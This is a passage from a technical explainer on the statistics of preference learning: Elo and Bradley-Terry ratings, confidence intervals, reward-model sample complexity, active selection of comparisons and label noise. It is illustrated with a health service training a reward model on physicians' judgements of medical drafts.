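Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, made the same change. Its organisers, LMSYS, first averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles, then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit because they had the whole history and most models were static (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Some hosted models do change, though. Two versions of GPT-4 were rated 49 points apart, and LMSYS began to list versions separately. The health service should list versions separately too if a supplier updates a candidate halfway through the judging.

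A batch fit does not correct for a badly wrong model of the data. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested eight datasets of games and votes, all of which departed significantly from the Bradley-Terry model. It also showed that if the model is wrong and the matchmaking uneven, both Elo and the batch fit can give the wrong order even with unlimited data. But when players had few games, as in tennis, with 53 games per player, Elo still predicted results better than more flexible systems that allow cycles. A more flexible system did better on Hearthstone, a card game, with over 4,600 games per deck. A simple model that is somewhat wrong can therefore be the better choice when data are sparse.

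### Intervals for rankings of language models

The bootstrap is a common way to check which gaps between scores are noise. It resamples the comparisons with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, refits the scores, and repeats this a few hundred times. The middle 95% of a model's refitted scores is its interval. The method needs no special formula and works for ranks as well as scores. Chatbot Arena's earlier intervals, which came from shuffled Elo ratings, were too wide because they included noise from the order of the games, and the bootstrap fixed this. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses 100 resamples.

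To estimate intervals for Elo-style ratings by resampling, a team has to choose what to resample. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which ranks 29 models on industrial maintenance from 633,252 pairwise outcomes, resamples whole questions because one question can yield up to 406 outcomes that are far from independent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) resamples single comparisons because the stored records don't identify the prompts. It warns that its intervals don't include variation from new generations, new training runs or a change of judge.

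With very large datasets, calculating confidence intervals with a formula is faster than bootstrapping them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the bootstrap with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. They chose the sandwich errors because the intervals were smaller. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the current leaderboard, also uses a formula. In its worked example, on a public dataset of about 140,000 votes, the top model's 95% interval is 13 points wide, whereas Elo with K = 20 would give an interval of about 163 points.

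### Responses are not players

Players in Tang and colleagues' data averaged 39 games each in StarCraft and 125 in chess. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts the over 26,000 comparisons for each model in Chatbot Arena with a typical preference dataset, in which each response appears once. If we gave those responses Elo ratings, starting from zero with K = 20, every one would end at +10 or −10, so the ratings would only repeat the labels.

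Yet reward models learn from such data, using almost the same update. Write w for the network's weights. One gradient step on a comparison that A won changes them by

Δw = step size × (1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))) × (∇r(A) − ∇r(B)),

where ∇r(A) is the direction in which changing the weights raises A's score fastest. The middle factor is Elo's S − E for a winner. In Elo the weights are the ratings themselves, so the last factor changes only two of them. In a reward model all responses share the same weights, so a judgement about ibuprofen and warfarin also shifts the scores of other drafts about blood thinners. Sports analysts do something similar when they estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or funding before it has played.

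Just as a schedule of games must connect the players being rated, the comparisons used to train a reward model must connect different kinds of response. If both drafts in every pair give the same advice about when to see a nurse, no number of comparisons will teach the reward model which advice is better. If a feature of the drafts shifts physicians' preferences only slightly, the number of informative pairs needed to detect it grows as the inverse square of the shift, as it does for two closely matched players.

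A reward model can keep improving even when every response is compared only once, because each new pair can bring in a drug, a symptom or a kind of mistake that earlier pairs did not cover. Games per item therefore does not carry over as a stopping rule. If the health service had 5,000 questions with two drafts each, applying the 70-game figure would take 350,000 judgements, and the service would learn a great deal about drafts it may never send.

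## How much data does it take to score responses nobody has compared?

A reward model represents each draft by its features, such as whether it mentions bleeding, and learns how much each feature should affect the score. The amount of preference data it needs therefore depends on how many distinctions it has to learn, not on how many drafts it scores.

### Counting features instead of responses

Suppose the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them:

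r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y).

Each φ is one feature of response y to prompt x, and each θ is a weight learned in training. To get the features, a team removes the last layer of a pretrained language model and takes the numbers that fed into it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that gives d = 4,096 features per response, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

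*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting such a score to n comparisons by maximum likelihood gives a squared error of order d/n. This is the squared difference between the estimated and true gaps between two responses, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Ranking a fixed set is the special case in which each item has a single feature of its own, so d is the number of items.

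The rate d/n describes how the error shrinks, but d alone doesn't give the required dataset size. With plenty of data and pairs near even odds, the average squared error is about 4d/n, by the same reasoning that gave the figures for ranking 20 models. Reducing the typical error in a gap to 0.5 therefore takes 16d comparisons, or about 65,500 for d = 4,096. If one response in every pair would win 95% of the time, each comparison carries about a fifth as much information, so the same accuracy takes about 345,000 comparisons, though larger errors would be tolerable with margins that wide.

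On the other hand, d can overstate the difficulty, because responses may hardly differ in most of the 4,096 directions. Write μ(j) for the variance of the difference between two compared responses in direction j, and ρ for the strength of a penalty on large weights. The proof by Zhu and colleagues contains the sum

effective dimension = Σ μ(j) / (μ(j) + ρ),

which they round up to d. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its variance is far above ρ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. Suppose that the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and that ρ is 0.0001. The effective dimension of the 4,096 features is then only about 154. The penalty has a cost, since it pulls every weight towards zero and adds an error that grows with ρ.

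This is one way a narrow range of prompts could help, because drafts about blood thinners probably differ in fewer ways than drafts on all topics. But a direction in which drafts seldom differ adds almost nothing to the sum, even if that direction separates safe advice from dangerous advice.

Teams that collect rankings can also learn more from each one by changing how they fit the reward model. Zhu and colleagues compare splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, with using the probability of the whole ranking. Both methods converge on the right weights, but the whole-ranking method is more efficient in large samples. In simulations with three features, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

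### When only a few features matter

Physicians may care about only a few of the 4,096 features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case in which only k of the d weights differ from zero and nobody knows in advance which ones. They prove that the best achievable squared error is then of order

(k/n) × log(d/k).

For d = 4,096 and k = 20, k log(d/k) is 20 × 5.32, or about 106. This replaces the 4,096 in the rate and is smaller by a factor of 38.

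If the team knew which 20 features mattered, the relevant number would be 20. The rest of the 106 comes from having to find them. There are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 features from 4,096, so identifying the right set takes 179 bits of information, and each comparison supplies at most one bit. The added amount is small because it grows with the logarithm of d, the number of candidate features. Doubling d raises 106 only to 120.

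The figure of 106 should not be read as a number of comparisons. Yao and colleagues give explicit constants for a case in which no margin exceeds 1. With d = 4,096 and k = 20, guaranteeing a typical gap error of 0.5 with 95% probability takes about 560,000 comparisons under their bound. This exceeds the 65,500 estimated above for all 4,096 weights only because the 560,000 is a worst-case guarantee and the 65,500 is an approximation. The same approximation gives 320 for 20 known features. The true requirement for 20 unknown features is presumably higher, but the theory doesn't establish how much higher.

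The method that achieves the sparse rate is also impractical, since it tries every set of k features. The usual substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this substitute comes close to the best rate if the features are not too strongly correlated. Without that condition, their bound on the squared error shrinks only as the square root of (k/n) log d, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. A language model's features were not designed to be uncorrelated, so a team can't count on the faster rate.

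### Does "narrow" mean that few features matter?

We could define a narrow domain precisely as one with a small k, where the standard of quality depends on only a few features. Some evidence suggests that preferences depend on only a few features, but most of it comes from general-purpose data.

Yao and colleagues trained the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 features, on two general datasets. Their penalty kept about 4.5% and 4.2% of the weights with 800 comparisons, and 7.5% and 7.2% with 3,200. At 7.5%, k is 154 features and k log(d/k) is about 400, a fivefold saving over 2,048. Accuracy also improved by at least 3% over training without the penalty. However, the number of features kept had not levelled off. Some of the growth came from weakening the penalty as the data grew, but weak features also become detectable only with more data. A k measured on a small dataset is therefore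 likely to be too low.

Estimates based on features that people can understand are smaller. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal numbers as a few active features from a large dictionary. Across seven preference datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at 5 to 10 concepts in six datasets. One such concept is whether a response has several paragraphs with headers. Formatting is easy to learn from comparisons, but it isn't what a medical project pays physicians to judge.

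These results weaken the case for assuming that a narrow domain has a small k. If general preferences also depend on only a few features, k does not distinguish a narrow domain from a broad one. A narrow domain can have a large k if its experts draw many fine distinctions that ordinary users would miss. The 119 principles that Lyu and colleagues distilled from physicians' checklists would give k log(d/k) of about 420 even if each matched just one of 4,096 features.

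The value of k also depends on how one describes the responses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found a smooth trade-off between using fewer features and accurately reproducing the network's activations, which is some evidence that no single set of sparse features is correct. A good description could make k small, and learning one takes millions of activations from ordinary text but no preference labels. *SparseRM* (2025) illustrates the possible gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Of the ten most prominent features it selected, four were directly about whether a statement was correct, including one for "untrue remarks".

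How much data the health service needs depends on whether the network already represents the distinctions its physicians make. If a feature for "misses a dangerous interaction" exists, a few hundred informative comparisons might be enough to find and weight it. If it doesn't, the reward model will use whatever else correlates with that mistake. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which response won but not why. It describes reward models that rely on how detailed a solution to a mathematics problem looks, even though judging correctness requires checking the work.

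### What do the comparisons teach?

The rates above assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Rattana Pukdee, Nina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar start from the data instead. For any two responses to a prompt, they ask how often each is the winner when the dataset contains that pair:

ω(A over B) = P(A wins, B loses) / [P(A wins, B loses) + P(B wins, A loses)].

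They call this the conditional preference distribution. It exists for any source of comparisons, whether or not the responses have true scores.

They then prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the winners and losers come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Suppose drafts like A make up 30% of winners and 10% of losers, while drafts like B make up 20% of winners and 40% of losers. Their scores are log 3 and log ½, a gap of 1.79, so the model predicts that A beats B 86% of the time. The formula for ω gives the same answer, since 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and 0.12/(0.12 + 0.02) is 86%.

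The Bradley-Terry model can fit pairs of textbook and model-written answers perfectly with a score that only measures how much a response resembles the textbook. A good fit on these pairs is therefore not evidence that the reward model has learned medicine.

Two responses are not independent when one is made from the other. If a physician corrects a draft and the project records the correction as the winner, the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data. Pukdee and colleagues warn about edited pairs like these, but note that independence is hard to test on data as complex as text.

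When the model is wrong, training still converges, but to the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs in the data. The choice of pairs can therefore change the scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The three scores are equal if each pair is compared equally often, but A scores higher than B if most of the comparisons are between those two.

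More data cannot remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences among 16 items and added cycles like this one. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted scores, measured against the closest Bradley-Terry scores, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Without the cycles, that average error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

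### From errors in scores to errors in order

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, so a reward model can be wrong about a gap and still get the pair right. Pukdee and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. The order can flip only if the error in the gap is at least as large as the true margin. Pick any threshold m. A pair comes out right if its margin is at least m and its error is less than m, and the share of pairs with errors of m or more is at most the average squared error divided by m². Hence

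accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least m) − (average squared gap error) / m²,

where accuracy means agreement with the true order, and one may choose the m that gives the best result.

Suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and 60% have a margin of at least 2. If the average squared error is 0.1, then m = 1 guarantees an accuracy of 80%. If the error is 0.4, both thresholds guarantee only 50%, which is no better than guessing. Real accuracy would be higher, because the bound allows for the worst arrangement of errors. The bound does explain why, when two projects have equally precise scores, the one with wider margins can be much more accurate.

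The average squared error in this formula is measured on the pairs the reward model will score in use, which may differ from its training pairs. To relate the two, Pukdee and colleagues generalise connectivity. Two score functions that the reward model could represent may disagree about the gaps on the training pairs and about the gaps on the responses it will score in use. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first disagreement to the second. It is zero if two functions differ only in how they value something that never varies within a training pair, such as the advice about when to see a nurse.

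For a fixed set of items, this definition of connectivity reduces to the number of items times λ₂, the graph measure from the ranking problem. For a weighted sum of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how the features vary in training with how they vary in use. Making a model more flexible cannot increase its connectivity, because a more flexible model contains more pairs of functions that might agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

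The bound on the squared error is proportional to a complexity term divided by connectivity. The complexity term grows with model flexibility and typically shrinks as 1/√n. This is slower than the d/n rate in the linear case, partly because the bound also covers other kinds of score function, including neural networks. In the paper's simulations, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was very low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing different pairs to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

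### Ten thousand pairs from the wrong domain

Pukdee and colleagues also tested these ideas on real preference data. They froze Llama 3.1 8B and trained four reward models on top of it, each a linear score fitted to 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four models on one shared set of UltraFeedback pairs, which a strong existing reward model had relabelled.

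| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of pairs, the reward model trained on HH-RLHF made 46% more mistakes than the one trained on UltraFeedback. SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, probably because it covered more of the differences that mattered in the test. UltraFeedback, which had wide margins and fairly high connectivity, did best. The four datasets don't rank in order of either margin size or connectivity alone. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity.

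Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in more than coverage. UltraFeedback's original labels and the test labels both came from an AI model, so some of UltraFeedback's advantage may reflect a shared standard of judgement. The learned margins are also only a proxy for the true ones.

The health service could still reasonably start with cheap general data, since a model trained on pairs from the wrong domain got 74% right, far better than chance. Continuing to add general data may be a poor choice, because PKU-SafeRLHF's connectivity is about a tenth of UltraFeedback's, and where the complexity term shrinks as 1/√n, making up for that takes a hundred times as many pairs. Accuracy actually fell by 7.4 percentage points, so this worst-case estimate exaggerates the effect of low connectivity here.

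### A good estimate can choose a bad answer

Low average error on the training pairs does not guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses, which we can recast as draft replies to a patient about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. Wrongly telling the patient the drugs are safe together has a weight of −1, and saying when to call the clinic has a weight of 0.1.

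| Draft | Says the drugs are safe together | Says when to call the clinic | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Physicians compare drafts 1 and 2, which both contain the dangerous advice, n − 1 times, and drafts 2 and 3 once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the physician has a 27% chance of preferring draft 2 to draft 3. If that happens, the fitted model gives the dangerous advice a positive weight, and best-of-N picks draft 1 or 2.

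Increasing n does not help, because the extra comparisons only give information about the value of mentioning the clinic. The average error on the dataset's pairs still tends to zero, since nearly all of them are between drafts 1 and 2. But Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss from choosing the top-scoring response stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1, and they confirmed the pattern in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model's scores away from the labelled data are learned rather than observed.

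Their remedy is pessimism, which means ranking responses by a cautious estimate of their score instead of the best estimate:

cautious score = estimated score − uncertainty.

The uncertainty is large for features that the comparisons rarely tested. In the example, the uncertainty about mentioning the clinic shrinks as 1/√n, but the uncertainty about the dangerous advice stays large because only one comparison tested it. Drafts 1 and 2 therefore get low cautious scores, and with enough data draft 4 ranks first.

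For a linear score, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most about √(d/n), multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This coverage requirement is weaker than connectivity, because the comparisons don't have to determine the value of every bad response. But a pessimistic policy cannot discover good responses of a kind the data never tested. If physicians have never judged a draft that offers a Sunday clinic appointment, the pessimistic score will penalize such drafts, however good they are.

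The uncertainty of a full neural network is hard to compute, so developers use substitutes. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL divergence penalty in RLHF as one, since it discourages the policy from moving to unfamiliar responses. The penalty is a good substitute only if the comparisons came from the starting policy or one close to it. If a health service labels drafts from one model and then trains another, the second model can stay well within its divergence limit and still produce responses that no physician has judged.

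Theorists disagree about how much explicit pessimism a project needs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defends using the best estimate directly, but in its simulations the comparisons come from the policies as they learn, not from a single batch of old labels. If a policy starts to favour draft 1, new comparisons will include it and physicians can correct the mistake. A project that will label only once cannot correct mistakes this way, so it has more reason to be cautious.

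### Features that change and preferences without a score

All the linear results treat the features as fixed. If no weighted sum of those features reproduces the physicians' standard, some error will remain however many comparisons are collected. Most developers therefore fine-tune the whole network, which lets training build new features but means the linear results no longer apply. For nonlinear scores, the error bound in Zhu and colleagues' appendix includes a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Using the number of parameters as d in the linear rate d/n does not work either, because d would be in the billions and the rate would wrongly imply that reward models cannot learn from 50,000 pairs.

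Sparsity may also matter less when the features can change. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks and applied their penalty to the last layer, accuracy rose by 0.9%, compared with at least 3% when the features were frozen. This may be because fine-tuning already concentrates the useful information in fewer directions, though their experiments don't test this. The sparse rate can help explain why a narrow project might need less data, but a team needs measured learning curves to decide how much to collect.

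Models more complex than a single score per response have more parameters to learn. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives each response several scores, each with its own weights. Separate scores for safety, completeness and clarity over 4,096 features would require more than 12,000 weights. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also considers a model that assigns a probability to each pair directly, which allows cyclic preferences. With prompts and responses described by five numbers each, that model has 125 parameters, while the Bradley-Terry version has 25.

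For a small project, the extra flexibility may do more harm than good. The health service has already decided that safety and accuracy come before clarity, so it can ask physicians to apply that order when they choose between drafts. This removes some of the cycles before labelling starts and gives the reward model one standard to learn.

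## Which comparisons are worth paying for?

A language model can write thousands of drafts for a few dollars, while each physician's judgement may cost $2 to $18. The health service can therefore generate far more candidate pairs than its physicians will label, and choose which ones they see. Statisticians study how to make such choices in the field of optimal experimental design.

### How much one judgement reveals

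Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. Write z for the differences between two drafts' features and p for the chance that a physician prefers the first draft. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one judgement adds

p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. With plenty of data, its inverse gives the variances of the estimated weights. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at even odds, and the table of products zzᵀ records which weights the pair tests. Two identical drafts have even odds, but z is zero, so a verdict on them reveals nothing.

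The total information matrix is the sum of the matrices from the separate judgements. A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that gives this total the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

For example, suppose two features, saying when to call the clinic and using plain language, are worth 2 points each. There are three candidate pairs.

| Pair | How the drafts differ | z | p | p(1 − p) |
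|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the first says when to call | (1, 0) | 88% | 0.105 |
| B | Only the first uses plain language | (0, 1) | 88% | 0.105 |
| C | The first says when to call, the second uses plain language | (1, −1) | 50% | 0.25 |

If a, b and c are the numbers of judgements on the three pairs, the determinant is 0.0110ab + 0.0262c(a + b).

| How the service spends 100 judgements | Determinant | Judgements needed to match the best plan |
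|---|---|---|
| All on C | 0 | No number is enough |
| 50 on A, 50 on B | 27.6 | 163 |
| 50 on A, 50 on C | 65.6 | 106 |
| Equally on A, B and C | 70.6 | 102 |
| 28 on A, 28 on B, 44 on C | 73.3 | 100 |

Pair C gives the most information per judgement, but used alone it can only show that the two features are worth the same, not how much either is worth. The best plan therefore mixes all three pairs. Splitting the judgements equally among them is almost as good, so careful selection gains little when every candidate pair is reasonably informative.

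The best plan also depends on the weights. If saying when to call were worth 4 points and plain language nothing, about half the judgements should go to pair B. Ulrike Graßhoff and Rainer Schwabe showed in 2008 that optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model can change substantially with the true scores. The service would need to know the weights in advance to choose the best comparisons, so in practice it has to alternate between labelling some comparisons and choosing the next ones.

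### Active reward modelling

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts with ten responses each, and sample 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs.
2. Run the current reward model on these candidates. The numbers that feed its last layer serve as the features, and its scores give an estimate of p for each pair.
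3. Choose a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs whose combined information has roughly the largest determinant.
4. Label the batch and retrain the reward model.

There are far too many possible batches to check them all in step 3. The algorithm instead ranks each pair by how quickly the determinant changes with the weight on that pair, which is proportional to

p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z,

where M is the total information in the candidate pool. The second factor is large when the two drafts differ in a way that few other candidates do. The physicians therefore get pairs with an uncertain outcome and an unusual difference.

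Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two general datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the same number of labels, reward models trained on D-optimal selections ranked unseen responses more accurately, chose better answers from 500 candidates, and varied less from run to run. D-optimal selection beat both the rule that picks pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50/50 and the rule that picks pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps. The researchers plotted its advantage over random selection as learning curves but didn't state a percentage of labels saved. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best, which would suit a service whose physicians label a few dozen pairs at a time.

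Comparing responses to different prompts improved every method in most cases, and the rule that favours even odds gained the most. These comparisons enlarge the pool from 22,500 pairs to about 25 million and put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. But the labels in the experiment came from large reward models, which can compare any two texts. A physician may struggle to say whether an answer about ibuprofen is better than an answer about a child's rash. Before buying many of these comparisons, the service should test whether its physicians agree on them.

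### Near-ties or clear winners?

Fisher information is higher for near-ties between drafts that differ in several ways, but near-ties are also the hardest pairs to order. If judges prefer one draft 55% of the time, identifying it as the better one with 95% confidence takes about 270 judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2025) gives a method that needs at most on the order of d²/Δ² queries, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and Δ is the gap in quality it has to resolve.

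One verdict on a near-tie is weak evidence of which draft is better, but many such verdicts on different pairs can reveal the weights. A reward model needs to learn those weights, which doesn't require settling any single pair.

The argument for near-ties assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is right. When two drafts are almost equal on everything the model represents, something it leaves out, such as one physician's liking for bullet points, can decide which draft is preferred. A large difference in quality usually outweighs such factors.

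*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) found that wide gaps can work better. Thirty open models wrote responses to each prompt, and nine selection rules each chose a pair. The table shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, after training on each rule's pairs. The starting score was 0.290.

| Selection rule | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
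| Random pair | 0.278 |
| Pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.297 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues report that their approach matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. But a language model supplied the labels, and its labels for near-ties may reflect quirks of its scoring more than real quality.

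The last row is a reason not to rely on wide gaps alone. Pairing a strong model with a weak one guarantees a gap, and those pairs were the best for training a policy directly. But a reward model can get such pairs right by recognising the winner's style, as it can with textbook answers.

Other evidence suggests that selection may not help at all. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection rule for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rule first selected the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. With policies of up to 7 billion parameters, it gave no consistent gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle.

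For a project that pays physicians, the lack of a gain would matter more than the extra computing time. Active selection's one benefit appeared when the team trained Gemma-2B, a small model, for harmlessness. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points. With active selection, the average score hardly changed.

The two studies may disagree because their candidate pools differed. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose among probably similar responses from a single policy. Selection can only help if the responses differ, so the health service should first collect varied drafts. If it then tries active selection, it should also label a random batch of the same size for comparison.

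### Adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Software for comparative judgement often pairs scripts with similar estimated scores. In 2015, the assessment researcher Tom Bramley showed with simulations that this adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability (SSR), a measure of how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between scripts.

To see why, suppose the judges simply toss coins, so that no script is really better than another. When scores are small, the Bradley-Terry fit gives each script approximately

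score = average score of its opponents + 4 × (win rate − ½).

With random pairing, the opponents' scores average about zero. The estimated scores then vary about as much as their standard errors predict, so SSR is about 0. With adaptive pairing, a script that wins its first few comparisons by luck is next paired with other lucky winners, and its estimated score rises because theirs are high. If its opponents' scores average half its own, the equation gives it a score of 8 × (win rate − ½), twice what random pairing gives for the same win rate. The variance of the scores is then four times as large, while the standard errors hardly change. SSR becomes (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75, even though every judgement was random.

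Active reward modelling is circular in the same way, because the model's own predictions determine which pairs enter the data. Its accuracy on those pairs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on others, so the project should test it on a separate set of randomly drawn pairs.

### Building pairs with best-of-N

A team can also shape its data when it creates the pairs. In one common method, the language model writes N drafts, a judge picks the best, and the team pairs that draft with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses how N affects the reward model.

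Write F for the share of the language model's drafts that are no better than a given draft. The analysis is simplest when the rejected draft comes from a separate random draw. If there are many possible drafts, the margin that a reward model learns between drafts y and y′ is then about

(N − 1) × log(F(y) / F(y′)).

The margin between a draft at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 for N = 2, which gives the better draft a 64% chance of winning. The margin rises to 1.76 for N = 4, or 85%, and to 8.8 for N = 16, or over 99.9%. With wider margins, the reward model needs fewer pairs to get the order right.

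A larger N reduces connectivity between drafts. With N = 16, the winner comes from the top 4% of drafts half the time, so the pairs provide little information about how to rank two poor drafts. When the rejected draft is one of the same N, both drafts come from the worse half in a quarter of pairs for N = 2, but in only one pair in 65,536 for N = 16.

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In their simulations, N = 2 matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more pairs. On real prompts, with a strong reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Larger values of N also helped with small datasets on real prompts, but small values only matched them as the datasets grew.

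A project that pays experts has to count the work of finding the best draft. The paper puts this at log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With N = 16, a knockout has 4 rounds but 15 comparisons. Building 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. Even if physicians could pick the winner after reading each draft once, they would have to read 32,768 drafts instead of 16,384.

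A large N makes sense for the health service only if something cheaper than a physician does most of the sorting. For example, a general language model could pick the best and worst of 16 drafts, and a physician could then compare those two. The physician still chooses the label, but the language model's selection determines which differences the physician sees. If the language model consistently misses one kind of mistake, the pairs it picks may seldom differ on that mistake. Including some randomly chosen pairs would guard against this.

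The mix of drafts matters as well as N. Suppose a dangerous draft is at the 10th percentile, so F = 0.1. If few drafts fall between it and an acceptable one, the acceptable draft might be at the 20th percentile, and for N = 4 the margin is 2.1. If many flawed but harmless drafts fall between them, the acceptable draft might be at the 50th percentile, and the margin grows to 4.8. When Pukdee and colleagues tested this on a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. The service should therefore keep its flawed but harmless drafts.

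### What a wrong label costs

Physicians sometimes misread a draft or click the wrong button. Suppose such slips flip a label at random with probability e. The chance that the recorded label favours the first draft is then q = e + (1 − 2e)p, so

q − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½).

Slips move every pair closer to even odds by a factor of 1 − 2e. By the inverse-square rule, they multiply the number of judgements needed for a near-even pair by

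1 / (1 − 2e)².

The multiplier is 1.2 at a slip rate of 5%, 1.6 at 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. At a 25% slip rate, a 55% pair needs about 1,080 judgements instead of 270.

When some labels are flipped, the better draft in a lopsided pair is still easy to identify, but the size of the margin is much harder to measure. If 95% of physicians prefer the first draft and 25% of labels are flipped, the recorded split is 72.5% to 27.5%. A majority of 11 labels still picks the better draft with 95% confidence. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training, however, would learn a margin of 0.97 instead of 2.94, and a method that corrects for the flips would need about 17 times as many labels as it would without them to measure the margin equally well.

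Physicians' estimated labelling error rate was 18%, which would give a multiplier of 2.4 if every error were a random slip. The true multiplier is probably lower, because some disagreement comes from near-ties, where the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that physicians will disagree.

### Experts or ordinary users?

The same formula gives the number of ordinary users' labels needed to replace one physician's label. In the data that Lyu and colleagues collected, users' labels matched physicians' about 62% of the time. If the physicians' labels in that comparison were all correct, users had an error rate of 38% and a multiplier of 17. Dividing by the physicians' multiplier of 2.4 gives about seven user labels. If 18% of the physicians' labels in the comparison were wrong, the number falls to about three.

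On these figures, users would be the better buy if a comparison costs $1 from a user and $18 from a physician, but not if the physician's price falls to $2. This calculation assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't hold for a bias that most users share. Users are better judges of whether a safe answer is easy to follow, so the service could ask them about pairs that physicians have already approved as safe and accurate.

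### A second opinion or a new pair?

Suppose the service can pay for three judgements. Three physicians could judge the same near-even pair, or each could judge a different pair. Both options give about the same total information if the service keeps all three labels. If it records only the majority verdict on the repeated pair, the three labels are worth 2.25 separately recorded ones. (The majority picks the first draft with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the probability that one physician picks it. Near even odds, this changes 1.5 times as fast as q, and 1.5² = 2.25.) The larger drawback of repeating a pair is that all the information is about one difference between drafts, while three different pairs can test three.

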